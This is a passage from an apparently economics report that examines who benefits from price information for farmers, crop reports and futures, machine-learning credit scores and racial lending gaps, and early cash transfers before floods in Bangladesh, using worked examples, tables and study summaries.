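To explain these results, Mitra and colleagues developed a model in which village traders collude, but traders at the local market compete with them. Suppose the wholesale price is equally likely to be 4 or 8 rupees a kilogram, and the traders know which it is but the farmer does not. The local market pays 2.5 rupees when the wholesale price is 4 and 4.5 when it is 8, and getting there costs the farmer 0.5. The farmer's outside option, which is to sell at the local market if the deal with the village trader fails, is therefore worth 2 or 4 rupees, or 3 on average.

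The village trader can offer 3 rupees every day. A farmer who does not mind risk has no reason to refuse, and because the offer never changes, the farmer cannot use it to work out the wholesale price. If the farmer learns the wholesale price each morning, the trader offers 2 rupees on bad days and 4 on good ones. Half of any change in the wholesale price now reaches the farmer, but the average offer is still 3 rupees.

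Suppose a new buyer starts buying at the local market and pays 0.5 rupees more, whatever the wholesale price. The village trader has to match that increase even if the farmer never sells to the new buyer.

| Price the farmer gets (rupees per kg) | Wholesale price 4 | Wholesale price 8 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No news, no new buyer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| News only | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| New buyer only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
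| Both | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

If the farmer dislikes risk, news can raise the average price without making the farmer better off. With the moderate dislike of risk used in the insurance example, a steady 2.91 rupees is worth as much to the farmer as an even chance of 2 or 4, so a trader could offer 2.91 to a farmer who gets no news. News would raise the average to 3, costing the trader 0.09 per kilogram, but the increase would only compensate the farmer for the added risk.

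A forecast gives the farmer imperfect information about the wholesale price. If it is right 75% of the time, the farmer's outside option is worth 3.5 rupees on average after a "high" forecast and 2.5 after a "low" one. The trader offers those amounts, and the farmer still averages 3 rupees. Pass-through rises from zero to only 12.5%, compared with 50% when the farmer knows the price for certain.

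The model assumes that the farmer's expectations are right on average. Suppose instead that the farmer thinks low prices are three times as likely as high ones. The farmer then expects only 2.5 rupees at the local market, so the trader can offer just that. Accurate news would raise the farmer's average price by 20%, from 2.5 to 3 rupees. In West Bengal, farmers' estimates of local market prices were close to the actual prices, so they probably were not too pessimistic about what they could get there.

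The low pass-through could also mean that traders insure farmers by paying a steady price and accepting losses when the wholesale price collapses. Mitra and colleagues doubt this, because few traders had agreed on prices in advance and there was no clear sign that traders lost money even when prices were lowest. Occasional losses are still possible, since the lower estimate of traders' margin at harvest was close to zero in the quarter of cases with the lowest wholesale prices.

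### Internet kiosks in Madhya Pradesh

Soy farmers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh gained price information and a new buyer at the same time. From October 2000, a private soy buyer set up internet kiosks showing wholesale prices, along with warehouses where farmers could sell to it directly. Goyal (2010), in *Information, Direct Access to Farmers, and Rural Market Performance in Central India*, found that soy prices in the state's markets rose after the kiosks arrived, and that farmers planted more soy.

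*Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and “Bargaining Spillovers”* (Hildebrandt, Nyarko and colleagues, 2015) estimates the price rise at about 1–3%. That is small for an individual farmer, but a rise in the market price also benefits farmers who never visit a kiosk. The increase in planting suggests that farmers expected the higher price to last.

Goyal's result fits the bargaining example, in which the new buyer, not the price news, raises the average price. But the buyer and the news arrived together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The company also chose where to put its kiosks, so the result is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. Farmers in Madhya Pradesh could already sell directly to wholesale buyers, according to Mitra and colleagues, so they started from a stronger position than potato farmers in West Bengal.

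### Where price messages raised prices

Farmers in Ghana gained from price messages alone, but only for one crop. Hildebrandt and colleagues studied 991 farmers in 100 communities in the north of the Volta region. They put closely connected communities in the same group and randomly chose half of the 90 groups. From October 2011, farmers in the chosen groups got weekly text messages with prices in four local and four urban markets.

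The messages raised the price farmers received for yams by 8–9%. For the median yam farmer, who sold 1,200 tubers a year, that meant an extra $114 in revenue. Prices for other crops, such as maize, did not change.

Hildebrandt and colleagues think the reason is that farmers and traders always bargain over yams, which have no standard market price. Maize farmers often accept the going rate. Yams were also the only crop that a noticeable share of farmers sold in city markets, which gave them an alternative to the trader's offer. Many farmers complained that traders falsely told them city prices were low. If farmers had believed this, they would have been too pessimistic, like the farmer in the example who gains 20% from accurate news.

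By the second year, farmers who got the messages were no longer earning clearly more than those who did not. The 2015 draft attributes this to gains in the comparison villages. Traders could not tell who knew the city price, so they may have raised their offers to everyone in areas where many farmers got messages. But the gap would also have closed if traders had found a way to bargain informed farmers back down. The published version, *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and 'Bargaining Spillovers'* (Nyarko, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023), is more cautious, reporting a 9% gain in the first year and "possibly" mixed indirect effects in the second.

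Fafchamps and Minten (2012), in *Impact of SMS-Based Agricultural Information on Indian Farmers*, tested a commercial service in Maharashtra that sent market and weather information to farmers' phones. They found no significant average effect on the prices farmers received. The trial covered 933 farmers in 100 villages (J-PAL, *Improving Price Negotiations and Profits through SMS-based Agricultural Information for Farmers*). Some farmers seem to have changed where they sold or how they graded their crops, but only slightly. Mitra and colleagues note that farmers in Maharashtra could sell directly to wholesale buyers. These farmers may therefore have already known the going price, as Ghana's maize farmers did.

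Uganda's government-backed Market Information Service, which collected prices and broadcast them on local FM radio in some districts, may have produced larger gains. In *Getting Prices Right*, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009) compared households with and without a radio across districts and found that better-informed farmers bargained for higher prices. Hildebrandt and colleagues cite gains of 13–15% from this study and a trial in Peru by Nakasone (2013).

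The Ugandan comparison was not randomised, and households with a radio may differ from those without one in ways that matter more in some districts than in others. This is a reason for caution, because when other researchers compared users of the Ghanaian message service with similar farmers who had not signed up, they estimated gains of 7–10% for crops on which the randomised trial found no effect.

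The broadcasts that helped informed farmers in Uganda may also have left uninformed farmers worse off than if there had been no broadcasts. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe a 2012 follow-up by Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which informed farmers changed how they marketed their crops, city prices fell, and traders then paid uninformed farmers less. In Ghana, uninformed farmers may instead have gained indirectly, perhaps because far fewer farmers received the messages.

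Cashew farmers in Guinea-Bissau also gained from price information. *Essays on rural economic development* (Schinaia, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 1,988 producers in 290 villages. Álvarez Pereira, Schinaia and Raiss Laval Tavares report that the information raised sale prices and led producers to spread their sales over more transactions. Some of the benefit reached other villages, probably because travelling buyers had already met informed producers.

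These results suggest that price messages help most when farmers bargain over the price, can sell to another buyer, and have been underestimating what their crop is worth. This explanation for the differences between places is plausible but untested, because no trial has varied these conditions separately.

### Finding a buyer in Uganda

Knowing that maize sells for more in the next district is little use to someone who doesn't know any buyers there. Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz (2026), in *Search Costs, Intermediation, and Trade*, tested this with Kudu, a free phone service that matches crop sellers with buyers. They randomly chose which of 110 Ugandan subcounties, home to almost three million people, would get it, and followed prices in 236 markets from 2015 to 2018.

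Price messages alone had no effect on trade or on price differences between markets. Bergquist and colleagues estimate that the matching service increased trade between the markets that had it by 7%, and trade across all markets by 1% after accounting for trade that moved away from other routes.

Few farmers used Kudu themselves. In the chosen areas, 26% of farm households ever posted an offer, and fewer than 2% completed a sale. Among traders, 80% posted an offer and 22% completed a deal. The median trader handled 25 tonnes of maize a year, about 30 times as much as the median farmer, so a trader could spread the cost of finding a distant buyer over far more maize.

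Farmers in areas with plenty of maize earned more, because traders competing to supply other areas bid up the local price. In areas that were short of maize, prices and farm revenue seem to have fallen, though these estimates are less certain. Traders' profits fell as price differences between areas narrowed, so although a trader gains by joining the service, they lose when all the others join too.

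This supports the view that who gains depends on markets. Farmers benefited without using the service, but only if they lived in certain areas. Across all the areas with the service, the estimated increase in farm revenue was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Futures prices and public crop reports

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a crop at a price fixed now, for delivery on a later date. Its price reflects what traders expect the crop to be worth on that date, though they may also demand payment for taking on risk. Many governments also publish crop reports. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, regularly estimates harvests and stocks. These reports mostly forecast quantities, but traders quickly work out what they mean for prices.

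Suppose today's price is $P$, the interest rate until delivery is $r$ and storage costs $k$. If traders are storing the crop and compete with one another, the futures price $F$ should be close to

$$F = P(1+r)+k.$$

A futures price above today's price does not mean that a farmer should wait to sell. If maize costs $100 a tonne now, interest is 5% and storage costs $10, the futures price should be about $115. A farmer who stores the maize and sells it at that price earns nothing extra after paying for interest and storage. If the futures price were much higher, traders could make an almost certain profit by buying maize, storing it and selling a futures contract.

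A crop report can still create value by improving decisions about how much to store. Suppose a district has 120 tonnes of maize now, and the next harvest is equally likely to be 40 or 80 tonnes. The price in dollars per tonne is 200 minus the number of tonnes people eat that season. Storage costs nothing and traders compete. With no report, traders store 30 tonnes, which makes today's price equal to the average price they expect next season. If a perfect report arrives before they decide, they store 40 tonnes ahead of a poor harvest and 20 ahead of a good one.

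| | Price now | Price after a poor harvest | Price after a good harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No report | 110 | 130 | 90 |
| Report of a poor harvest | 120 | 120 | — |
| Report of a good harvest | 100 | — | 100 |

The report raises farmers' combined receipts over the two seasons by an average of $200, all of which goes to farmers who sell next season. Traders break even on average with or without the report, but with it they no longer risk a loss. Consumers lose $100, measured as the fall in the difference between the most they would have paid for the maize and what they did pay. The overall gain is therefore $100.

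Consumers gain and farmers lose when demand responds less to price. Suppose people cut their consumption by only about 0.5% when the price rises by 1%, which is closer to their response for a staple food, and the price is still $110 when they eat 90 tonnes. The same report then makes consumers about $480 better off and reduces farmers' receipts by about $240. Farmers lose because better storage prevents the worst shortages, and the high prices during those shortages had raised their total receipts.

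The report can affect a farmer who has never heard of it. In the first version of the example, anyone selling maize now gets $120 before a poor harvest and $100 before a good one, because traders bid for stock or hold back. Farmers get these prices only if traders compete for their crop. In West Bengal, a 1-rupee rise in the wholesale price raised the price farmers received by only about 0.04 rupees, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, a report that added $10 to the wholesale price of a tonne would add 40 cents to the farmer's price.

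Early access to the report would be valuable, as with India's monsoon forecasts. A trader who sees the report a day early can buy at $110 and sell at $120, so it matters that governments release such reports to everyone at once.

### Who can use a price forecast

Farmers can act on a price forecast by storing their crop or by selling it in advance on the futures market. Both are easier for farmers with money.

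Suppose again that maize sells for $100 a tonne at harvest and costs $10 to store. In a remote area with few traders, the price might rise to $140 before the next harvest. A farmer with savings, who gives up 5% interest by waiting, gains $25 a tonne from acting on an accurate forecast. A farmer who has to borrow at 30% to cover household expenses gains nothing, even if both understand the forecast equally well. Loans that let farmers store grain could help the second farmer gain too.

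Some small farmers do store their crops. In the West Bengal sample, farmers sold 43% of their potatoes straight from the field, put 29% in cold storage and kept 17% at home. In an earlier draft of the paper, Mitra, Mookherjee and colleagues (2016) report that news of wholesale prices led to more storage, but only among the few farmers who received the daily calls. Their other options did not change, so this suggests that price information can affect when people sell. Potatoes have to leave cold storage by the end of November, so a forecast for December would not help a farmer decide how long to keep them there.

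Hedging is much harder for small farmers. A standard corn contract in Chicago covers 5,000 bushels, or about 127 tonnes. The farmers in the Ugandan study grew an average of 1.25 tonnes of maize a year, so one contract would cover about a century of harvests. Anyone who sells a futures contract must also deposit cash, and add more if the price rises. And the contract gives little protection if the local price does not follow the one in Chicago. A cooperative or a large trader could hedge for many farmers, but the farmers would benefit only if it passed on the better or steadier price.

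Price forecasts can also help farmers choose what to plant. This benefit is harder for the trader to take away, because a farmer can switch crops before any bargaining begins. But if many farmers switch to the same crop, its price falls, as with millet in the earlier example. A price forecaster, unlike a rain forecaster, therefore has to allow for how farmers will respond to the forecast.

### Testing price forecasts

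The trials above tested information about current prices, in one case alongside weather information, so they don't show whether forecasts of later prices would raise sellers' incomes. Researchers could find out by adapting the four-group test for seasonal forecasts, with a new buyer or affordable storage as the means to act. They would need to assign whole trading areas to each group, as Bergquist and colleagues did with subcounties, because traders may change their offers to everyone in an area.

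The researchers should measure income after storage costs, spoilage and interest, since a farmer can get a higher price by waiting and still end up poorer. They should also follow people who never receive the forecast, including those who buy most of their food. The trial should cover both years when prices rise and years when they fall. If the West Bengal model is right, a forecast alone would make farmers' prices follow the market more closely without making farmers better off on average. Only the areas with new buyers or storage would show a lasting gain.

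Researchers could run a cheaper test using existing crop reports. When a report surprises traders, wholesale prices jump within minutes. Researchers could record what farmers receive over the following days, in villages with many competing buyers and in villages with few. If farmers' prices move only where many buyers compete, more accurate reports would do little for farmers elsewhere.

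## Credit scores and the borrowers they describe

A borrower can't ignore a credit score the way a farmer can ignore a price report, because the lender is the one who uses the score. The borrower's alternative is another lender, who will probably check a similar score.

The borrower may also be unable to change what the score measures. Credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, mostly using records of past debts. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had been at least 90 days late on a payment in the previous four years, most often on a phone, TV, electricity or gas bill. Differences in income and wealth explained at most 10–35% of such gaps between groups. Where people grew up explained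 at least half of the gaps between home towns, and a 30-year-old applying for a mortgage can't change that or their payment history.

Credit scores can improve, but slowly. Bakker and colleagues sorted people aged 23–30 into fifths by their 2008 scores. The gap between the second and fourth fifths was 134 points that year and still 122 points in 2020. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) argues that research on machine-learning credit scores has focused on the initial decision and neglected whether rejected applicants have a fair chance of approval later.

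### Splitting a pool of borrowers

Suppose 200 people each want to borrow 100 to start a business. If the business succeeds, it returns 130 and the owner repays the loan. If it fails, nobody gets anything back. Nobody will therefore pay more than 30% interest. Lenders compete, and each needs to get back 105 on average per loan. If a borrower repays with probability $p$, the interest rate $r$ has to satisfy

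$$p(1+r)=1.05.$$

An old score sorts the 200 people into two pools of 100. In the better pool, 90% would repay, so lenders charge everyone 16.7% interest. In the worse pool, 75% would repay, so lenders would have to charge 40%, and nobody borrows at that rate. A more precise score then divides each pool. Half of the 200 people live in the north and half in the south.

| Old pool | Chance of repaying | North | South | Rate with old score | Rate with sharper score |
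| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 97% | 48 | 12 | 16.7% | 8.2% |
| Better | 84% | 16 | 14 | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Better | 66% | 6 | 4 | 16.7% | Refused |
| Worse | 90% | 12 | 28 | Refused | 16.7% |
| Worse | 65% | 18 | 42 | Refused | Refused |

Sixty borrowers now pay about half as much interest as before, thirty pay 50% more, and ten can no longer borrow. But forty people who didn't qualify under the old score can now get loans, so the number of borrowers rises from 100 to 130.

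The single rate had pooled borrowers' risk. People in the old score's better pool gained 12 each on average, and the sharper score raises their average gain to 13.9 because lenders stop funding ten businesses that on average return less than they cost. But people who dislike risk and don't yet know how the sharper score will classify them may prefer the old one, as in Hirshleifer's argument about insurance.

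The gap between north and south shrinks when measured by approvals but grows when measured by interest rates. Approvals rise from 70% to 76% in the north and from 30% to 54% in the south, so the approval gap shrinks from 40 points to 22. Borrowers in both places used to pay 16.7%, but northern borrowers now pay 13.1% on average and southern borrowers 17.0%, a gap of 3.9 points.

### Machine learning and US mortgages

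*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of machine learning in lending, found a similar pattern in records of 9.37 million US mortgages that lenders issued between 2009 and 2013. The records include each borrower's race, income and credit score, and whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years, which only 0.74% did.

Fuster and colleagues compared three ways of predicting these defaults, none of which used race. The simplest was a standard logit model, which adds up the effects of income, credit score and other information. The second divided income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value into bands, as lenders often do. The third was a random forest, which combines 500 decision trees and can find interactions between variables by itself.

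The random forest was slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.857 for the model with bands. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

Switching between these two models lowered the predicted risk of more than half the borrowers in every racial group. That share was only slightly more than half among Black and Hispanic White borrowers, and about 10 percentage points higher among Asian and non-Hispanic White borrowers.

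Fuster and colleagues simulated a market in which competing lenders charge just enough to cover their costs, to find out what this would mean for loans. Because a higher rate makes default more likely, lenders cannot break even on some borrowers at any rate, and they refuse them. The table shows how the simulated results change when lenders switch from the model with bands to the random forest. Average rates are in percentage points above or below the market average.

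| Borrowers | Approved | Average rate | Spread of rates within the group (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 92.4% → 93.3% | −0.108 → −0.123 | 0.274 → 0.322 |
| White, non-Hispanic | 90.3% → 91.1% | −0.083 → −0.090 | 0.296 → 0.356 |
| White, Hispanic | 85.6% → 86.4% | −0.031 → −0.008 | 0.333 → 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% → 79.3% | +0.022 → +0.060 | 0.365 → 0.461 |

The approval gap between Black and non-Hispanic White borrowers narrowed slightly, from 12.6 percentage points to 11.8, while the gap in average interest rates grew from 0.105 points to 0.150. On the average Black borrower's loan of $173,000, that 0.045-point increase adds about $78 in interest in the first year.

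Most of that is a wider gap between groups rather than absolute harm. Among borrowers whom lenders would approve under either model, average rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers barely moved, from −0.04 to −0.03, while those for White and Asian borrowers fell from −0.10 to −0.12. These figures are rounded, so the breakdown is approximate. Much of the rise in the average Black and Hispanic rate seems to come from lenders replacing some risky borrowers with even riskier ones, who pay more. Some individuals were still badly hurt. Under the random forest, 2.9% of Black and Hispanic borrowers lost approval, while 3.9% gained it.

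The study used real loans and defaults but simulated the approvals and rates. Everyone in the data already had a mortgage, so the study can't show how a better model would treat people whom lenders had turned away. Government-backed companies bought over 90% of these loans and partly set their prices, so actual rates depended less on lenders' own predictions than they do in the simulation.

The finding on approvals may be less solid than the one on rates. The 2018 abstract reports slightly more credit for every racial group, but the abstract of the published version, *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), mentions only the wider gaps in rates. Other economists cite a 2020 version as a warning that approvals for disadvantaged groups could fall.

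### Better curves or guesses about race?

A model that never sees race can still raise one group's predicted risk more than another's, for two different reasons.

Suppose two equally large groups have the same average income. Everyone in one group has a middle income, while the other group is half rich and half poor. The true risk of default is 11% for poor people, 5% for people with middle incomes and 3% for rich people. A model that fits a straight line to these figures predicts 10%, 6% and 2%, so both groups average 6%. A more flexible model predicts all three risks correctly. This raises the mixed group's average predicted risk to 7% and lowers the middle-income group's to 5%, although the model has only learned how income affects default.

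Now suppose instead that risk falls in a straight line with income, but people in the mixed group are 2 points riskier than people in the other group with the same income. The true risks could again be 11%, 5% and 3%, and the flexible model would make the same predictions, but this time by using very high and very low incomes as a sign of group membership. Fuster and colleagues call the first mechanism flexibility and the second triangulation.

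The two are impossible to tell apart in this example, but in real data they overlap only partly. Fuster and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when they replaced the older model with a random forest that also used the borrower's race. Adding race to the older model without switching to the random forest produced only 2–8% of that improvement, depending on the measure of accuracy. They concluded that triangulation by itself explains at most 8% of the gain, and that a ban on using race would therefore do little to protect minority borrowers from the new model's effects.

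The 8% figure is a share of the gain in accuracy, not of the effect on Black borrowers, who held only 2.5% of the loans. A change can matter a lot to them and barely affect overall accuracy. Adding race to the older model raised the average predicted risk for Black borrowers from 1.6% to 1.9% but made the model only slightly more accurate. The random forest was also better at predicting who was Black or Hispanic from the other information. I think the evidence supports a large role for flexibility, but leaves more room for triangulation than the 8% figure suggests.

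### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Fuster and colleagues held the information fixed and changed the model. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked instead whether lenders have equally good information about everyone. They linked credit records for 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and on people's social and economic characteristics.

Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. Measured by AUC, it was 7–9% less accurate for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. To include rejected applicants, they checked whether those applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

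A noisy score hurts good borrowers in a group that lenders consider risky on average. In the earlier example, forty people in the worse pool would repay 90% of the time, but the old score can't separate them from the other sixty. Noise can also help risky borrowers in a safer group. The ten riskiest borrowers in the better pool got loans only because the old score couldn't distinguish them from the rest.

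Blattner and Nelson found that the difference in accuracy between groups came mainly from thin or unrepresentative records. Some applicants have only a few years of history or only one type of loan. Differences in the contents of people's files explained about half of the difference in accuracy. Training a separate model for each group hardly reduced it, even with machine learning and hundreds of variables. The problem can perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders refuse cannot build a record of repayment.

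In a simulated mortgage market where scores were equally precise for all groups, the gaps in approval rates shrank by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to lend to all along. This effect on approvals is simulated, although the difference in accuracy was observed. The simulation leaves out interest rates, so it can't show whether the newly approved borrowers would pay more than others.

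### A machine-learning score that raises low-income borrowers

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic in *Credit Scores* about what a better model can do with existing records. They trained a machine-learning model on credit files from a panel of one million US households and compared it with a widely used commercial score. Both predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years.

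The new model raised the AUC from 0.856 to 0.906. The improvement was largest for the poorest fifth of consumers, for whom the AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.855. The model gave less weight to the length of a person's credit history and to recent applications for credit, which tend to count against young and low-income people.

Albanesi and Vamossy then ranked everyone from riskiest to safest by each score. Compared with other consumers, those in the poorest fifth rose about 4.5 percentiles under the new model, and people under 30 rose 2.3. People in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic rose 1.0. A percentile equals about 5.5 points on the old score.

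The model mainly helped people who deserved a better ranking. Low-income consumers who went on to avoid default rose about 6 percentiles, while Albanesi and Vamossy's estimates imply that those who defaulted fell by less than 1. They write that the defaulters would lose 7 percentiles, but that is roughly the difference between the two groups.

These predictions were checked against real defaults, but no lender used the new score. A ranking also doesn't directly show who would get a loan or at what price. Moving one person up moves someone else down, and a person can rise several percentiles without crossing the cut-off for approval.

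### How far do these studies conflict?

| | Fuster and colleagues | Blattner and Nelson | Albanesi and Vamossy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Borrowers who got mortgages | Mortgage applicants | Consumers with a credit file |
| Comparison | Older model against machine learning, with the same information | The same score across different groups | Commercial score against machine learning |
| Observed | Defaults and predicted risk | Accuracy of scores | Defaults and rankings |
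| Simulated | Approvals and interest rates | Approvals | None |

Albanesi and Vamossy say their results contradict the fear that machine learning will hurt disadvantaged borrowers. But their mortgage evidence on race agrees with what Fuster and colleagues found. When they matched credit files to mortgage records that give each person's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell about 1 percentile compared with other mortgage borrowers, while low-income and young borrowers still rose.

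The results also depend on the baseline each study used. The older model that Fuster and colleagues used for comparison already included the borrower's commercial credit score, along with income and loan details. Albanesi and Vamossy replaced the commercial score itself, so they had more of its errors to correct. A more accurate score could therefore help low-income people across consumer credit and still widen racial gaps in mortgage rates.

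Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure race. Albanesi and Vamossy measure the gain for minorities by where people live, which Bakker and colleagues show can be misleading. The company behind VantageScore used ZIP codes as a stand-in for race and found no racial bias in its score. Bakker and colleagues used each person's own race and found that among people aged 35–42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind within four years, compared with 47% of White people. If a score understates Black borrowers' average risk like this, a more accurate one may lower their standing.

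This is consistent with the finding that scores are noisier for minorities, because a score can be too favourable to a group on average and still fail to identify its most reliable members. Correcting both errors would help some Black borrowers and hurt others.

Findings conflict on whether a better model can make up for thin credit records. Blattner and Nelson found that machine learning hardly narrowed the difference in accuracy between groups, but in Albanesi and Vamossy's data it cut the AUC gap between minority areas and others from 0.062 to 0.029. Their data include many people who had already missed payments (27% of consumers in minority areas), whereas Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants. A model might be much better at ranking people with past defaults without helping to choose between plausible mortgage applicants. Running both models on the same applicants, with each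 person's race recorded, would show whether this explains the disagreement.

### What happened when lenders adopted new scores

Evidence from lenders that changed their methods is scarcer. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies a company that sold used cars on credit to Americans with low incomes or poor credit records. Until June 2001, it didn't look at applicants' credit histories and required everyone to put down at least $600. It then began to score applicants and raised the minimum to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest.

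Before the change, almost a quarter of high-risk applicants bought a car. Afterwards, fewer than half as many did. Low-risk applicants were about as likely to buy as before, but they got bigger loans and better cars. Interest rates changed little, because the company already charged nearly everyone close to the legal maximum. The score affected down payments and loan sizes instead.

The company kept much of the benefit, and its profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan. Cars sold to low-risk buyers cost the company $431 more than before, but their prices rose by $1,125. In the earlier example, all the gains go to borrowers because every lender gets the sharper score at once. If only one lender had it, that lender could win the sixty safest borrowers by charging just under 16.7%, although 8.2% would cover its costs. The other lenders would be left with forty people who repay 79.5% of the time.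 They would need to charge 32%, so they would stop lending to this pool.

It's unclear how much the high-risk applicants lost. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70% to 62% after scoring began, which was still high. Some of those who went without a car avoided losing a down payment and damaging their credit record further, but others may have needed the car to get to work. Einav and colleagues observed real purchases and repayments, but they compared one year with another, so something other than scoring could have caused part of the change. Adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made the estimated increase in profit per buyer slightly larger.

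Scoring may also replace what a dealer knows about a customer. The 2009 draft of *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* found little sign that profits at different dealerships became more alike, but the version published in 2013 reports that they did. This suggests that the score may have made up for some dealers' poorer judgement.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform that approved and priced them automatically. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3–8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. This suggests that Black borrowers paid less than their risk would justify and women paid more.

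The platform did not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt a similar model from the same information. Their model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. The researchers then simulated a model that included race and gender, which US law forbids. In the simulation, approvals fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers' average interest rate rose by 0.8 points. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a change that hardly affects overall accuracy can still greatly affect one group.

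More data can help some borrowers and hurt others. *Buy Now Pay Less Later* (Laudenbach, Molin and colleagues, 2025) uses more than a million loan applications to a bank that also lets shoppers pay for small purchases later. Unlike other lenders, the bank could see how applicants had handled these purchases. It was more likely to approve customers who had used the service, and it charged them less, but it was less likely to approve those who had paid late. These are observed decisions, though people who choose to pay later may differ from other applicants.

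FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) simulated lending decisions using credit files and bank-account records for accounts opened in 2018–19. Machine learning increased approvals by up to 4% without raising lenders' default risk. Adding bank-account data had a smaller effect. All the groups examined benefited to some extent, but the study had little data on people with thin or no credit files, who might have the most to gain.

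Small businesses may also benefit. *How AI provides an edge in lending* (Williams, 2025) describes research led by a University of Missouri economist that compared US banks. Banks that used more AI lent to businesses farther from their branches, charged lower rates and had fewer defaults. These banks may also be better run in other ways, which may explain some of the differences.

### From interest rates to wealth

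None of these studies measures whether more accurate credit scoring makes some groups wealthier than others. Wider gaps in interest rates are a poor guide to differences in wealth, because a person who borrows at a high rate may be better off than one who can't borrow at all.

In the example with 200 people, the sharper score raises the average gain from borrowing from 8.5 to 12.2 in the north and from 3.5 to 6.5 in the south, counting people without loans as zero. Southern borrowers now pay more than northern ones, but the average gain across all southerners almost doubles. The gap between the two regions' average gains grows from 5.1 to 5.8, while the ratio of northern to southern gains falls from about 2.5 to 1.9. The south would do worse if the newly approved businesses failed more often than the score predicted, or if a single lender charged everyone 30%.

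To settle the question, researchers would need lenders to introduce a more accurate score in some places before others, preferably in random order. They would have to randomise whole local markets rather than individual lenders. If only one lender in a market adopts the score, its rivals may end up with riskier customers and raise their rates, which would harm people in the comparison group.

Researchers should follow everyone who might have applied before the change, not only those who got loans, because some people stop applying once they expect a refusal and others turn to payday lenders or pawn shops. The most useful measure would be each person's net worth over ten years or more, including home equity and debts. Researchers should report it by race, age and initial wealth, and separately for people who gained access to credit and people who lost it. Much of this tracking is feasible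 in the United States, because Bakker and colleagues have already linked credit files to tax records and to survey data on wealth.

A shorter study could follow people just above and just below a lender's cut-off. If those who narrowly get a loan have more wealth five years later, approvals probably matter more than small differences in rates. If many of them default and end up poorer, as could easily happen with the car loans, letting more people borrow would not narrow the wealth gap.

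## Interventions that changed who gained

Poor people miss out on the benefits of forecasts for different reasons. Some have no cash when a flood warning comes, or have to sell their crop when prices are lowest. Others misunderstand the forecast, or cannot borrow because a lender's prediction counts against them. Researchers have studied remedies for each obstacle, but most measured only the average effect on people who got help, not the gap between them and everyone else.

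### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

In July 2020, forecasts showed that the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh was about to flood severely. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, had decided in advance which forecast would trigger payments. It sent 23,434 poor households 4,500 taka each through digital wallets, enough to feed a household for about two weeks. On average, the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the recipient's area. In 2019, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

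*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 of these households with 2,235 others on the same aid lists. The others got nothing because they had no working account with bKash, the only wallet company that WFP used.

| | No cash | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
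| Children ate three meals the previous day (about three months later) | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 (about three months later) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The first row is the most striking, but it relies on what a smaller group of households remembered five months later.

This was not a randomised trial, so people with a working account may differ in other ways from people without one. The recipients had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on anyone's income or wealth before the flood. Among people with no schooling, the gains in children's meals and life satisfaction were similar, but the effects on preparations and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

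The payment may also have worked as a warning. Only 60% of the households that received no transfer reported hearing that a flood was coming, and a sudden transfer from WFP could have alerted recipients who had not heard. Pople and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of having money to spend.

The cash went to very poor households, so it may have narrowed the gap between them and better-off people, but the study had no better-off group to compare them with. It probably opened a gap among the poor. WFP reached 38,000 listed households by phone but paid fewer than two-thirds of them. It left out those without a working bKash account, so a household's ability to benefit from the forecast depended partly on having one.

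### Does the same cash do more if it comes early?

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned villages to get the same cash payment at different times, to test whether aid agencies should act on forecasts. Comparing cash with no cash couldn't show this, because cash also helps after a flood. The trial covered 138 villages in Nepal in 2022, where each household got about $115, and 300 in Bangladesh in 2024, where each got about $41. Everyone received a flood warning.

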